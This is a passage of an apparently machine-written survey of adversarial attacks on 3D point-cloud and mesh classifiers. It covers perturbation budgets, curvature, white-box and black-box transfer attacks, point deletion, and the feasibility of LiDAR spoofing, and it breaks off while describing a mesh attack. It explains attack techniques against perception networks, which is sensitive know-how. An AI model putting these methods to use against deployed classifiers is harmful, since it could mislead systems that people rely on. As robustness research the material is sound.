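# Adversarial attacks on 3D shape classifiers: threat models, perturbation budgets and curvature distortion

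## 3D shapes as data, and the attacks borrowed from images

A 3D shape classifier is a neural network that takes a digital model of an object, such as a scanned human body or a chair from a design program, and labels it. An outsider can deliberately cause it to make mistakes, as with networks that classify photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define an adversarial example as an input modified very slightly to make a classifier err, often too slightly for a person to notice.

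Research on adversarial attacks began with images, where the attacker adjusts pixel values. On a 3D shape, the attacker moves the surface, and what counts as a small change is less obvious. One measure is how far the points of the surface have moved. Another is curvature distortion, which measures how differently the surface bends as the average change in mean curvature between the original and the altered shape.

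### Meshes and point clouds

A triangle mesh consists of points called vertices, the edges that join them, and the flat triangles that the edges enclose. A point cloud is a set of points sampled from a surface, with no record of which points are neighbours. Depth cameras and laser scanners produce raw data in this form (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018, *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*). The geometry of either kind can be written as a matrix $X \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times 3}$, a table whose n rows each hold the x, y and z coordinates of one point. A mesh also has connectivity, which is a list of its edges and triangles. *Generating Adversarial Surfaces via Band-Limited Perturbations* (Mariani, Cosmo and colleagues, 2020) attacks meshes of bodies, faces and animals. It allows each edge to belong to at most two triangles, so a surface may have a boundary but never branches.

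Reordering the rows of a point cloud does not change the object, so a classifier has to give the same answer for every ordering. But an attacker who only moves existing points keeps the rows in their original order, so row 17 of the altered matrix still matches row 17 of the original. This matching is called a correspondence, and it makes it possible to subtract one shape from the other.

Researchers also scale their shapes to a common size before training, because the significance of a displacement of 0.05 depends on the size of the object. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, sample 1,024 points from the faces of each model, in proportion to face area, and scale the cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1. Mariani and colleagues scale their meshes to a surface area of 1. Readers therefore have to convert displacements before comparing them across papers. A ball with a surface area of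 1 has a radius of only about 0.28, so a displacement of 0.05 is almost 18 per cent of its radius, compared with 5 per cent for a ball of radius 1.

### How a surface bends

The curvature of a curve at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. For a surface, a plane that contains the perpendicular at a point cuts the surface along a curve, which has a curvature at that point. As the plane turns about the perpendicular, that curvature varies between a largest and a smallest value, the principal curvatures $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$. Their average is the mean curvature, $H = (\kappa_1 + \kappa_2)/2$, and their product is the Gaussian curvature, $K = \kappa_1 \kappa_2$.

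On a plane, every slice is a straight line, so all of these curvatures are zero. A cylinder of radius r has curvature 1/r around its circumference and zero along its length, so H = 1/(2r) and K = 0. On a sphere of radius r, every slice is a circle of radius r, so H = 1/r and K = 1/r². At a saddle point, the surface bends upwards in one direction and downwards in the other, so the principal curvatures have opposite signs and K is negative.

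The cylinder shows why we need both quantities. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube of radius r doesn't change any distance measured along the paper, so the Gaussian curvature, which depends only on those distances, stays at zero. The mean curvature rises from zero to 1/(2r) because it depends on how the surface sits in space. Doubling an object's dimensions halves its mean curvature, and a sphere has a mean curvature of 1 if its radius is 1 but of about 3.5 if its area is 1.

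### The vibration patterns of a surface

A Fourier series writes a signal along a line as a sum of sine waves. If one keeps only the slow waves, what remains is a smooth approximation of the signal. Curved surfaces have waves of their own, and the tool for finding them is the Laplace-Beltrami operator, the counterpart on a surface of the ordinary second derivative. Given a function on the surface, for instance a temperature at each point, the operator measures how far the value at a point departs from the values just around it. Its eigenfunctions are the patterns $\phi_i$ that it merely multiplies by a number:

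$$\Delta \phi_i = \lambda_i \phi_i, \qquad 0 = \lambda_1 < \lambda_2 \le \lambda_3 \le \dots$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ behaves like a squared frequency. The first pattern is constant, the next few vary slowly across the whole object, and those far down the list ripple over short distances. With the first k of them one can approximate any function f on the surface,

$$f \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle \phi_i, f \rangle\, \phi_i ,$$

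where the bracket, an integral over the surface, measures how much of each pattern f contains. Mariani and colleagues cite a theorem on the quality of this approximation: the squared error is at most $\|\nabla f\|^2/\lambda_{k+1}$, where the numerator adds up the squared steepness of f over the surface. Smooth functions therefore need few patterns, and no other sequence of orthogonal functions has a tighter bound of this kind. A displacement of a surface is just three such functions, one for each coordinate, so an attacker can build it from these patterns as well. A band-limited perturbation uses only the smoothest ones.

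On a mesh, the computation becomes a matrix eigenvalue problem. Each edge gets a weight from the cotangents of the two angles opposite it, and each vertex gets a third of the area of the triangles around it. A standard solver then returns each pattern as a column with one number per vertex. A point cloud has no triangles, but one can build temporary ones around each point and continue in the same way.

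### The networks and their data

PointNet, the network of Qi and colleagues, is the usual victim in work on point clouds. In outline it computes

$$f(X) = \gamma\Big(\max_{x \in X} h(x)\Big).$$

PointNet applies one small network h to each point separately, turning its coordinates into a list of features (1,024 in the design that Qi and colleagues tested for robustness). It then takes the maximum of each feature over all points, and another network γ converts these maxima into class scores. The maximum doesn't depend on the order of the points, so reshuffling the rows doesn't change the scores. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) explains that DeepSets, a closely related design, uses a sum instead. PointNet also contains two auxiliary networks that align the points and their features.

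Because the network keeps only the maximum value of each feature across all points, a limited set of "critical points" determines the output, at most one for each feature. Qi and colleagues deleted half of the points from their test shapes, and accuracy fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 per cent, depending on how they chose the points to keep. This shows robustness to accidental loss of points, but an attacker who knows the network can target the critical points directly, as Xiang and colleagues did when they looked for places to add new points.

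For meshes, Mariani and colleagues used a network with three layers of spectral filtering. These filters strengthen or weaken the vibration patterns in a signal on the mesh, as an equaliser does with the frequencies in music. Between the layers, a simplification step merges edges to make the mesh coarser, and a final dense layer produces the class scores.

Most of the shapes discussed below come from five datasets. The ModelNet40 split comes from Qi and colleagues, and the splits for the other datasets come from Mariani and colleagues.

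| Dataset | Shapes | What the network predicts | Training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 12,311 design models of rigid, man-made objects | one of 40 object categories | 9,843 and 2,468 models |
| FAUST | human bodies | one of 10 poses | 8 and 2 people |
| SHREC'14 | 400 scans of 40 people | one of 10 poses | 32 and 8 people |
| CoMA | face meshes of 13 people with changing expressions | the person's identity | 90 and 10 per cent of each sequence |
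| SMAL | 600 synthetic four-legged animals | one of 5 animal families | 480 and 120 meshes |

ModelNet40 is old, but *3D-ANC* (2025), a paper on defences, still reports results on it for the newer networks DGCNN and PCT. Some of its categories are hard even for people to tell apart, which makes it a weaker test of attacks. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) gives chair and stool as an example, and uses only 16 categories with distinctive shapes for most experiments. Among the deformable datasets, FAUST leaves two bodies for testing, so a success rate on it is measured on few shapes. The undefended classifiers have accuracies of 90.1 per cent on FAUST, 96.6 on CoMA and 98.2 on SMAL, and PointNet reaches 89.2 per cent on ModelNet40.

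### The size of a displacement

Attacks on images mostly measure change with $L_p$ norms, which also work for 3D shapes when the points of the original and altered shapes correspond. If V is the altered matrix minus the original, its L2 norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and its L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among its entries.

A cloud of three points is a matrix with nine entries. If an attacker moves one point by 0.03 along x and another by 0.04 along y, the perturbation has an L2 norm of $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016} = 0.05$ and an L-infinity norm of 0.04. If the attacker instead changes all nine coordinates by about 0.0167, the L2 norm is again 0.05, but the L-infinity norm drops to 0.0167. An attacker can therefore shift every point slightly under an L-infinity limit, or move a few points far under an L2 limit.

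Papers on 3D shapes use the term "L2 norm" inconsistently. Mariani and colleagues report an "L2-norm" that is the average distance between matching vertices. In the example, that average is 0.023 for the attack on two points and 0.029 for the attack on all three, although both attacks have the same L2 norm in the strict sense.

### Two optimisation schemes

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from what an attacker would ideally like to find: the smallest change δ for which the network assigns the altered input x + δ to a chosen wrong class t. Optimisation software copes badly with that condition, so they replace it with a penalty on the logits, the raw class scores $Z_i$ that the network computes before it turns them into probabilities:

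$$f(x') = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')\Big).$$

Suppose that a network gives a bottle the scores 6 for "bottle", 4 for "vase" and 1 for "lamp", and that the attacker wants "vase". The penalty is 2. It shrinks as the score for "vase" catches up, and it reaches zero when no other class is ahead. The attacker then minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x + \delta).$$

When c is zero, the best solution is to change nothing. A very large c secures the misclassification but lets the change grow. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a form of binary search to look for the smallest c that still caused a misclassification. When they compared seven possible penalties, they ran 20 rounds of search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. The best penalty led to changes about a third the size of those from the worst, the cross-entropy loss that earlier attacks had favoured.

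Xiang and colleagues adapted this scheme to point clouds. They multiply the size of the change by the constant, instead of the penalty, so a larger constant means a smaller change. By moving existing points, with the change measured in L2, they made PointNet predict the chosen class every time. Their version has no equivalent of the image attack's limit on pixel values, which must lie between black and white. Coordinates can take any value, so only the distance term keeps a point near the surface.

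The gradient-sign method works the other way round, from a limit fixed in advance. The gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input shows, for each coordinate, whether an increase or a decrease would make the correct answer less likely. The original one-step version moves every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction. Kurakin and colleagues take many small steps instead and trim the result after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as projected gradient descent:

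$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

L is the loss, y is the correct label, α is the step length, and Π maps the input to the nearest point in the allowed set. If that set is an L-infinity ball of radius ε, the projection clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.05, a coordinate that started at 0.40 and moved to 0.47 is clipped to 0.45. Kurakin and colleagues warn that the attack is not guaranteed to cause a misclassification. Mądry and colleagues found that runs from many random starting points, up to 100,000 for a single image, ended at very similar losses, and they conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better.

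Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, present penalizing the size of a change and capping it as equivalent ways to pose the same problem. But the size of the change in a Carlini-Wagner attack is a result that shows how little was enough for that shape, while in a gradient-sign attack it mostly reflects the ε that the experimenter chose.

Liu and colleagues applied the gradient method to point clouds. They considered limiting the change in each coordinate, the distance each point moves, and the L2 norm of the perturbation across the whole cloud. With that norm limited to 1, a single step fooled PointNet on 58.8 per cent of the ModelNet40 shapes it had classified correctly, and ten steps fooled it on 90.1 per cent. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, a perturbation of this size would move each point by about 0.03, which is hard to see on an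 object of radius 1. But the gradient varies widely between points, and those with a large gradient can end up well away from the surface.

Outliers of this kind were the main flaw of the early 3D attacks. *PWAVEP* (2026), a paper on removing such perturbations, describes those attacks as direct adaptations from images. To address the outliers, Wen and colleagues added a term that keeps the local curvature of the altered cloud close to that of the original. Their attack is still strong. In the tests of *3D-ANC*, it cut the accuracy of an undefended DGCNN on ModelNet40 to 4.8 per cent.

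## What the attacker knows, wants and may change

The attacks described so far read the network's gradients and edit a digital copy of the shape. But a company may keep its network private, and someone standing in front of a depth camera has no file to edit. A threat model states the assumptions about what the attacker knows about the classifier, which error they want it to make, and which changes to the shape are allowed. An attack's success depends heavily on these assumptions. Xiang and colleagues made point clouds that fooled PointNet every time but fooled another network, DGCNN, in only 1.9 per cent of cases.

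### Knowledge

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute its gradients. Mariani and colleagues assume this access, and attackers who have it nearly always succeed. Tang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*, ran seven white-box attacks on three networks and two datasets. They tuned each attack for its highest success rate, and every one reached 100 per cent. The attacks differed in how much they distorted the shape. For PointNet on ModelNet40, the largest average Chamfer distance was more than six times the smallest.

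An attacker without the target's parameters can attack a substitute network that they know fully and hope that the altered shape also fools the target. Mariani and colleagues point out that the attacker can train the substitute on the target's outputs. But in most experiments on 3D shapes, the substitute is another published network trained on the same dataset. Researchers call such a transfer attack "black-box", although the attacker knows the target's categories and has its training data, or something very close to it.

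Third, the attacker can submit shapes to the target and observe its outputs. *3DHacker* (2023) introduced a hard-label version of this attack for point clouds, in which the attacker sees the predicted class but no scores. The attack first blends point clouds in the frequency domain to produce one on the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. It then moves this cloud along the boundary to reduce the perturbation. *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (2024) uses the same two steps but takes curvature into account when moving the cloud. Both methods must query the target repeatedly to find which direction to move the cloud, so an operator can make them harder by limiting the number of queries.

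*NoPain* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) needs neither queries nor a substitute model. Its attack uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a shape into a short list of numbers, its features, and the other rebuilds the shape from them. The attack uses optimal transport, a method for matching one distribution to another with the least total movement, to look for places in the feature space where neighbouring shapes differ abruptly. It then averages a shape's features with those of a neighbour across such a border and decodes the result into a point cloud. Some of these clouds may not be adversarial examples. Li and colleagues expect samples from these places to mix categories, and a shape halfway between a chair and a stool has no clear label for the classifier to get wrong.

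### Goals

An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, which on ModelNet40 means any of the 39 other classes. The gradient attack of Liu and colleagues is untargeted. A targeted attacker wants one particular label. Mariani and colleagues, for example, deform a body taking a wide step until the network classifies it as standing. Xiang and colleagues ran only targeted attacks on PointNet, because untargeted ones are easier with the same methods. When they passed the altered clouds to other networks, hardly any were given the chosen label, so for those networks they counted every error as a success. Success rates in different papers may therefore refer to different goals.

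Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each shape, which takes time. A universal attack computes one perturbation meant to work on many shapes, and a mesh attack discussed below does this using the spectrum of the surface. Attacks can also target models other than classifiers. SAGA, another mesh attack discussed below, makes an autoencoder reconstruct a shape different from its input.

### Permitted edits

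Xiang and colleagues write the point $x_i$ of a cloud x as $x_i + \delta_i$ after it moves, and a cloud with added points as $x' = x \cup z$, where z is the set of new points. Deleting points leaves a subset of x. On meshes, Mariani and colleagues let the attacker move vertices but not add or remove them or change any edges. An attacker who interferes with a sensor changes its returns, the individual readings it assembles into a point cloud.

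Wen and colleagues expect an attack to be stronger the more points it can adjust, so they rank moving points as the most effective kind of edit and deleting them as the least effective. PointNet's use of maxima may be another reason for this ranking. Leaving aside the alignment networks, moving a point can raise or lower the feature maxima, while adding one can only raise them and deleting one can only lower them.

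Dai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Unrestricted 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, train a generator to produce realistic point clouds from scratch that the target network misclassifies. A perturbation budget does not apply because there is no original shape from which to measure a change. The constraint is instead that the cloud must look like a real object of its intended class.

### The first systematic attack on point clouds

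Xiang and colleagues published the first extensive study of attacks on networks that take point clouds as input. They attacked PointNet, with the usual 1,024 points per shape in a ball of radius 1. They took 25 test shapes from each of the ten largest ModelNet40 classes and tried to turn each shape into each of the other nine classes, which makes 2,250 attacks per method.

Attacks that moved existing points had an average L2 perturbation norm of 0.30. Spread evenly over the cloud, that would be a shift of about 0.01 per point, or 1 per cent of the radius. The easiest pair of classes needed a norm of 0.09 and the hardest 0.47.

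New points have no counterpart in the original, so Xiang and colleagues measured the squared distance from each one to the nearest original point. Their Hausdorff measure takes the largest of these distances, and their Chamfer measure takes the average. Because the space of possible positions is too large to search, the attack starts the new points at the original's critical points, which determine PointNet's output, and then moves them by optimisation. The attacker can discard points that hardly move, since they do not change the shape.

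The attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time with both measures. The Hausdorff measure penalises only the farthest point, so the attack used more points, 88 on average, and kept them all fairly close. The average Hausdorff value of 0.0105 is a squared distance and corresponds to about a tenth of the radius. With the Chamfer measure, the attack used 51 points on average, but a few stood out more, because one distant point can have little effect on an average over many near ones.

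In the remaining variants, the attacker adds one to three compact groups of points. To find promising positions, Xiang and colleagues collected the critical points of eight objects from the target class and looked for places where they were dense. The groups are either free-form clusters, which the attacker tries to keep small and near the object during optimisation, or miniature airplanes, which the attacker may deform slightly.

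| Edit | What the optimisation keeps small | Success rate on PointNet (%) | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move existing points | L2 norm | 100 | 0.30 |
| Add single points | Hausdorff measure | 100 | 0.0105, with 88 points |
| Add single points | Chamfer measure | 100 | 0.00027, with 51 points |
| Add 1, 2 or 3 clusters | cluster diameter and Chamfer measure | 78.8, 98.2, 99.3 | diameter 0.54, 0.31, 0.18 |
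| Add 1, 2 or 3 airplanes | L2 change to the airplane and Chamfer measure | 54.6, 93.8, 97.3 | L2 change 0.55, 0.08, 0.02 |

A single cluster has to be more than half as wide as the object's radius, and it still fails in a fifth of cases. With three clusters, each can be a third of that size. Three small airplanes around a bottle would still be obvious to anyone, so Xiang and colleagues rely on people seeing the additions but not finding them suspicious. Such an attack meets the definition of an adversarial example only if "small or unnoticeable" is taken to include "plausible".

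### Deleting points, and budgets that count

Xiang and colleagues didn't let the attacker remove points, because they wanted the cloud to keep covering the object's surface. Zheng, Chen and colleagues studied point removal in *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (2018), and defined a point's contribution as the rise in the network's loss when that point is removed. Testing every combination of points would take far too long, and removal has no gradient because a point is either present or absent.

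Their way round this is to slide a point towards the centre of the cloud instead. Every centred cloud has its middle in the same place, so a point there says almost nothing about the object's class. Zheng and colleagues checked the idea on thousands of pairs of clouds. In each pair they deleted 100 points from one copy and moved the same 100 points to the centre in the other, and PointNet gave both copies the same label more than 95 per cent of the time. Sliding does have a gradient, which leads to the saliency score

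$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^{2},$$

where L is the loss and $r_i$ is the distance of point i from the centre. A high score means that moving the point inwards would raise the loss steeply. The attack deletes the five points with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the remaining points, and repeats.

After the attack deleted 200 of 1,024 points, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 was 44.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent after 200 random deletions. The best strategy Zheng and colleagues derived from the critical points, deleting those that determine the most features, left it at 58.1 per cent. Under the attack, accuracy fell to 58.5 per cent for PointNet++, a successor that applies PointNet to nested regions of the shape, and to 64.2 per cent for DGCNN. DGCNN links each point to its neighbours, which may help it compensate for missing points. Deletions chosen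 using PointNet also considerably reduced the other two networks' accuracy, so the attack transfers to some extent.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) describes another way to choose the points, in which the attacker picks points at random and deletes those whose absence makes an error more likely. The attacker needs the network's output probabilities but, in principle, not its gradients.

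A limit on how far points move is the wrong kind of budget for deleting or adding points. If an attacker deletes 100 points, the remaining points stay where they were, so the displacement is zero. If the attacker instead moves those 100 points a distance of 0.7 each to the centre, the L2 norm is 7, more than twenty times what Xiang and colleagues needed. Yet PointNet almost always treats the two resulting clouds alike. An attacker can also add a thousand points on top of an existing one, and every distance to the original cloud remains zero. The copies leave PointNet's maximum unchanged, but they alter the sum that a network such as DeepSets takes over the points.

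The natural budget is a number of points. For additions, Xiang and colleagues count the new points that end up farther than a threshold T from the original cloud:

$$\mathrm{Count}(S, S') = \#\{\, y \in S' : \min_{x \in S} \|x - y\| > T \,\},$$

with T = 0.01. A count changes in jumps, so gradient methods cannot minimise it directly. Xiang and colleagues therefore minimised a distance and reported the count alongside. Their figures show that the two can diverge: under the Chamfer measure, the easiest pair of classes took 58 added points and the hardest took 49.

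A limit on the number of points changed can also apply to attacks that move points. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) presents a single framework for moving and adding points, designed to alter as few as possible. In one example, changing 15 selected points out of 1,024 is enough to make PointNet misclassify the shape.

But the number of deleted points alone is a poor guide to what a person would see. Zheng and colleagues' random and targeted deletions each remove 200 points, but their effects are very different. The targeted points also tend to lie close together, so a lamp may lose its base. Zheng and colleagues report that people, too, mistook several of the thinned clouds for other objects, and that removing 5 per cent of a bench's points could be enough to mislead a human viewer. In such cases the shape itself has changed, so the network's answer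 is hardly an error.

### Who could make these changes

Anyone who supplies a mesh file, or can overwrite it before the classifier reads it, can move its vertices anywhere and change its connectivity. Mariani and colleagues rule out connectivity changes by analogy with images, where the attacker alters pixel values but not the pixel grid. This restriction is convenient because it preserves the correspondence between the original and perturbed surfaces, but the file format doesn't enforce it.

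Likewise, a person with write access to a stored scan can move, add or delete points at will. Without that access, they have to work on the object or the sensor. Mariani and colleagues ask what makes an attack on 3D data "legitimate", and compare it with attacks on networks of users and products, where fake accounts and fake reviews are familiar. The equivalent for individual points would be tampering with a depth sensor, by deliberately miscalibrating it or firing lasers at it, which they consider harder to do. They add that moving, adding or deleting points changes which points are neighbours, and so attacks the representation of the surface more than the surface itself.

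The way LiDAR works supports their view. The sensor sends out a laser pulse in a known direction and calculates the distance from the time the pulse takes to return. A false pulse can change the distance recorded along that direction, but it cannot easily move the point sideways. Miscalibration gives even less control, since it would presumably shift many readings together. Most point-cloud attacks, however, assume control over all three coordinates of every point. Wen and colleagues mention that an adversarial cloud could guide a LiDAR spoofer, a device that feeds a sensor false returns, but the spoofer would have to place those returns very precisely.

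Xiang and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to create their scattered extra points in the physical world. Their airplane shapes have a more concrete physical equivalent, because they chose them to represent small drones hovering around an object. An attacker can also delete points physically by covering part of an object, although people would see the cover.

Mariani and colleagues prefer a slight, smooth change of the whole surface, such as a small change of pose, which avoids the need to control individual points. But in their experiments the deformation exists only in the mesh file, and a real person would struggle to reproduce it to within a few per cent of body size. A manufactured object can match a computed shape more closely, and researchers have printed altered objects and scanned them again, as discussed below. For now, the best-supported threat is an attacker who can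 edit a file.

### Transfer attacks in 2025 and 2026

Such an attacker may still know nothing about the network. Early attacks transferred poorly between networks because the perturbations depended on peculiarities of one set of weights. When Xiang and colleagues gave the clouds with moved points to PointNet++, it misclassified 3.9 per cent of them. A second PointNet, trained from different starting weights, misclassified 5.5 per cent. With three added clusters, the second PointNet misclassified 48.3 per cent, but PointNet++ misclassified only 8.9 per cent and DGCNN 16.9 per cent.

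Newer attacks try to alter features that many networks depend on. Liang, Du and Zhou (2025), in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, observe that different architectures rely on largely the same features to classify a point cloud. Their attack, CFG, estimates each feature's importance and concentrates on corrupting the important ones, while a further term limits the largest deviation. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) works through the medial axis, a kind of inner skeleton of the shape. In its tests on two other datasets, the point-moving attack of Xiang and colleagues, which later papers call 3D-Adv, fooled unseen networks at most 3.2 per cent of the time.

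*Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) further restricts what the attack can change. Its method, CoSA, compresses each shape with an autoencoder and describes it as a mixture of a few prototypes, which are typical members of its class. The attack may change the prototypes only along a few shared directions, and the decoder turns the changed mixture back into a point cloud. These restrictions are meant to keep the perturbation from fitting features peculiar to the substitute model. The attack is untargeted and works under an L-infinity limit.

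The following rates are for ModelNet40 with a limit of 0.18. The attacker computes each perturbation on DGCNN and then tries it on PointNet, the transformer PCT and the state-space model PointMamba.

| Attack | PointNet (%) | PCT (%) | PointMamba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 3.6 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| MAT-Adv (medial axis) | 27.8 | 21.8 | 53.9 |
| CFG | 29.3 | 36.5 | 70.9 |
| CoSA | 39.7 | 45.7 | 73.4 |

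CoSA has the highest rates in this comparison, but not in every one. With PCT as the substitute, CFG's rate against PointMamba is slightly higher, at 75.6 per cent to CoSA's 74.3. With PointMamba as the substitute, CFG's rates against the other networks fall to between 10 and 13 per cent, while CoSA's stay between 33 and 46. On ScanObjectNN, a dataset of real indoor scans with noise and missing parts, CoSA's rates with DGCNN as the substitute are between 64 and 78 per cent. These are higher than on ModelNet40 against PointNet and PCT, but lower against PointMamba.

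Tang and colleagues also tested how much each part of the design contributes. When built on PointNet, a version of the attack with neither prototypes nor shared directions fooled DGCNN in 27.4 per cent of cases. Shared directions alone raised this to 32.2 per cent, prototypes alone to 52.3, and both together to 55.1. Most of the gain therefore comes from the prototypes, which rebuild the shape out of typical members of its class.

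That gain comes with more distortion. On PointNet, CoSA's average L2 distance is about 25 times that of 3D-Adv, and its Chamfer distance is more than 40 times as large. CFG distorts the shapes even more. Part of CoSA's distortion may come from its autoencoder rather than the attack, because the autoencoder does not reproduce shapes exactly. Passing a shape through it gives a Chamfer distance of 0.00066, compared with 0.00175 for the finished adversarial example. The limit of 0.18 is also generous, since it would let every coordinate of an object of radius 1 move by 18 per cent of the radius. Tang and colleagues also tried 0.45, but this raised transfer rates from PointNet by only three to five percentage points, so the formal budget seems to restrain the attack less than the penalty on Chamfer and Hausdorff distance does.

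NoPain, which uses no classifier, has higher success rates in its own tests. On ModelNet40, the better of its two versions fooled PointNet every time and three other networks in 83 to 89 per cent of cases, with Chamfer distances between 0.0022 and 0.0027. It took 0.026 seconds per shape, compared with 6 to 52 seconds for the transfer attacks in the comparison. One of those attacks, SI-Adv, moves points along the surface's tangent plane and had a higher success rate than NoPain on PCT, at 91.3 per cent. Tang and colleagues include neither SI-Adv nor NoPain among their eight comparison attacks, so it is unclear which method transfers best. Some of the misclassifications counted as NoPain's successes may come from reconstruction alone, because its autoencoder, like CoSA's, loses detail.

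When DGCNN was trained with adversarial examples, the success rate of CoSA attacks transferred from PointNet fell from 55.1 to 30.1 per cent. Deleting random points before classification did not help, as the rate was still 58.2 per cent. Tests of defences often assume a less capable attacker than this. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025), for example, generates its adversarial clouds once, on PointNet++, and evaluates every defence on them. This does not test how well a defence would hold against an attacker who knew of it and adapted the clouds to it.

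## Changing the surface or only the points that sample it

An attacker who moves the points of a cloud may be deforming the surface they were sampled from, or may only be choosing an unusual sample of the same surface. If an attacker slides each of 1,024 points on a sphere of radius 1 by 0.05 along the surface, the L2 norm of the perturbation is about 1.6, more than five times the average that Xiang and colleagues needed to fool PointNet, but the sphere is unchanged. The points may now be sparse in some places and crowded in others, and a network trained on evenly sampled shapes may classify the cloud differently. Resampling the sphere gives an ordinary cloud and removes the attack. If the attacker had instead pushed the points near the top outwards, the resulting bump would also appear in a new sample.

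Wen and colleagues note that a perturbed cloud can combine changes to the surface with changes to which points sample it, and that resampling the surface easily defeats an attack that changes only the choice of points. In *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) similarly distinguish "distributional" attacks, which shift every point slightly on or near the surface, from "shape" attacks, which deform the surface more strongly in a few places.

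One of their distributional attacks resembles the sphere example. It limits how far each altered point can be from the original surface, rather than from the original points, so sliding points along it adds nothing to the distance. In an earlier version, Liu and colleagues set this limit to zero. With a limit of 0.05, the attack fooled PointNet on 89.8 per cent of more than 2,000 ModelNet40 shapes and PointNet++ on 98.8 per cent, but DGCNN on only 34.5 per cent.

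### The resampling test

A tester can check whether an attack has changed the surface by reconstructing a mesh from the altered cloud, drawing new points from the mesh and classifying them. Wen and colleagues reconstruct the mesh with Points2Surf, a neural network that fits a surface to a point cloud. They draw the new points by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen.

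A failed attack is hard to interpret in this test, because reconstruction introduces errors and can destroy a real deformation. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows examples in which small perturbations of the points become strong noise on the reconstructed mesh. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, also gives uncertain reconstruction as a reason that attacks succeed less often in the real world. A successful attack is easier to interpret, at least if it is targeted, because a reconstruction error would rarely produce the label the attacker chose.

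### Pushing points along the normal

In *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to create objects that still fool a network after they are resampled. Their method, which later papers call the kNN attack, keeps neighbouring points close together and favours changes that deform the mesh.

Wen and colleagues extend their own attack, which already penalises changes in local curvature, in two ways. They first add a term that penalises uneven sampling. It is the average, over all n points of the cloud, of a product $a_i b_i$. The first factor checks how many points lie near point i:

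$$a_i = \frac{(q_i - q)^2}{q}, \qquad q = n\,\frac{r^2}{R^2}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the number of points in a small ball of radius r around point i, and q is the number that ball should contain. R is the radius of a ball that encloses the whole cloud. With 1,024 points, R = 1 and r = 0.1, the target is about 10. A ball with 10 points makes $a_i$ almost zero, while a ball with 20 makes it 9.3. The second factor, $b_i$, measures how uneven the spacing is. For each point in the small ball, it takes the difference between the distance to the nearest neighbour in the ball and the spacing that the same number of points would have in a regular hexagonal pattern. It squares this difference, divides by the regular spacing and averages the results over the ball. Because the two factors are multiplied, uneven spacing adds little to the penalty where the count is right.

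The other addition is iterative normal projection. After each gradient step, the algorithm finds the original point p that lies nearest to the moved point $\tilde p$. It then keeps only the part of the displacement that is perpendicular to the surface at p:

$$p' = p + \langle \tilde p - p,\; n_p\rangle\, n_p ,$$

where $n_p$ is the surface normal, a vector of length 1. At the top of the unit sphere the normal points straight up, so a move from (0, 0, 1) to (0.01, 0, 1.04) becomes a move to (0, 0, 1.04). The rise stays and the slide disappears. But the nearest original point can change from one step to the next. A point that slides more than halfway towards its neighbour snaps to the neighbour's normal, and two points may then sit above the same spot. The uniformity term discourages such crowding.

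Wen and colleagues ran the resampling test on every ModelNet40 test shape that the network had classified correctly, with 10,000 points per shape and a random wrong class as the target. On PointNet, 19.7 per cent of the attacks still succeeded after resampling. Before any resampling, the basic version of their attack, without the two additions, had succeeded on PointNet every time in a test with 250 shapes. They don't give that rate for the extended version. If it was also near 100 per cent, reconstruction and resampling together undid about four attacks in five.

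### Moving the vertices of a mesh

Zhang and colleagues avoid reconstruction by starting from a mesh. Their Mesh Attack moves the vertices and leaves the list of triangles unchanged. In every iteration it samples points from the altered triangles, passes them to a point-cloud classifier and carries the gradient back to the vertices. This is possible because each sampled point is a weighted average of the corners of its triangle:

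$$p = \lambda_1 v_1 + \lambda_2 v_2 + \lambda_3 v_3, \qquad \lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3 = 1.$$

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first corner receives 50 per cent of the point's gradient, the second 30 per cent and the third 20 per cent.

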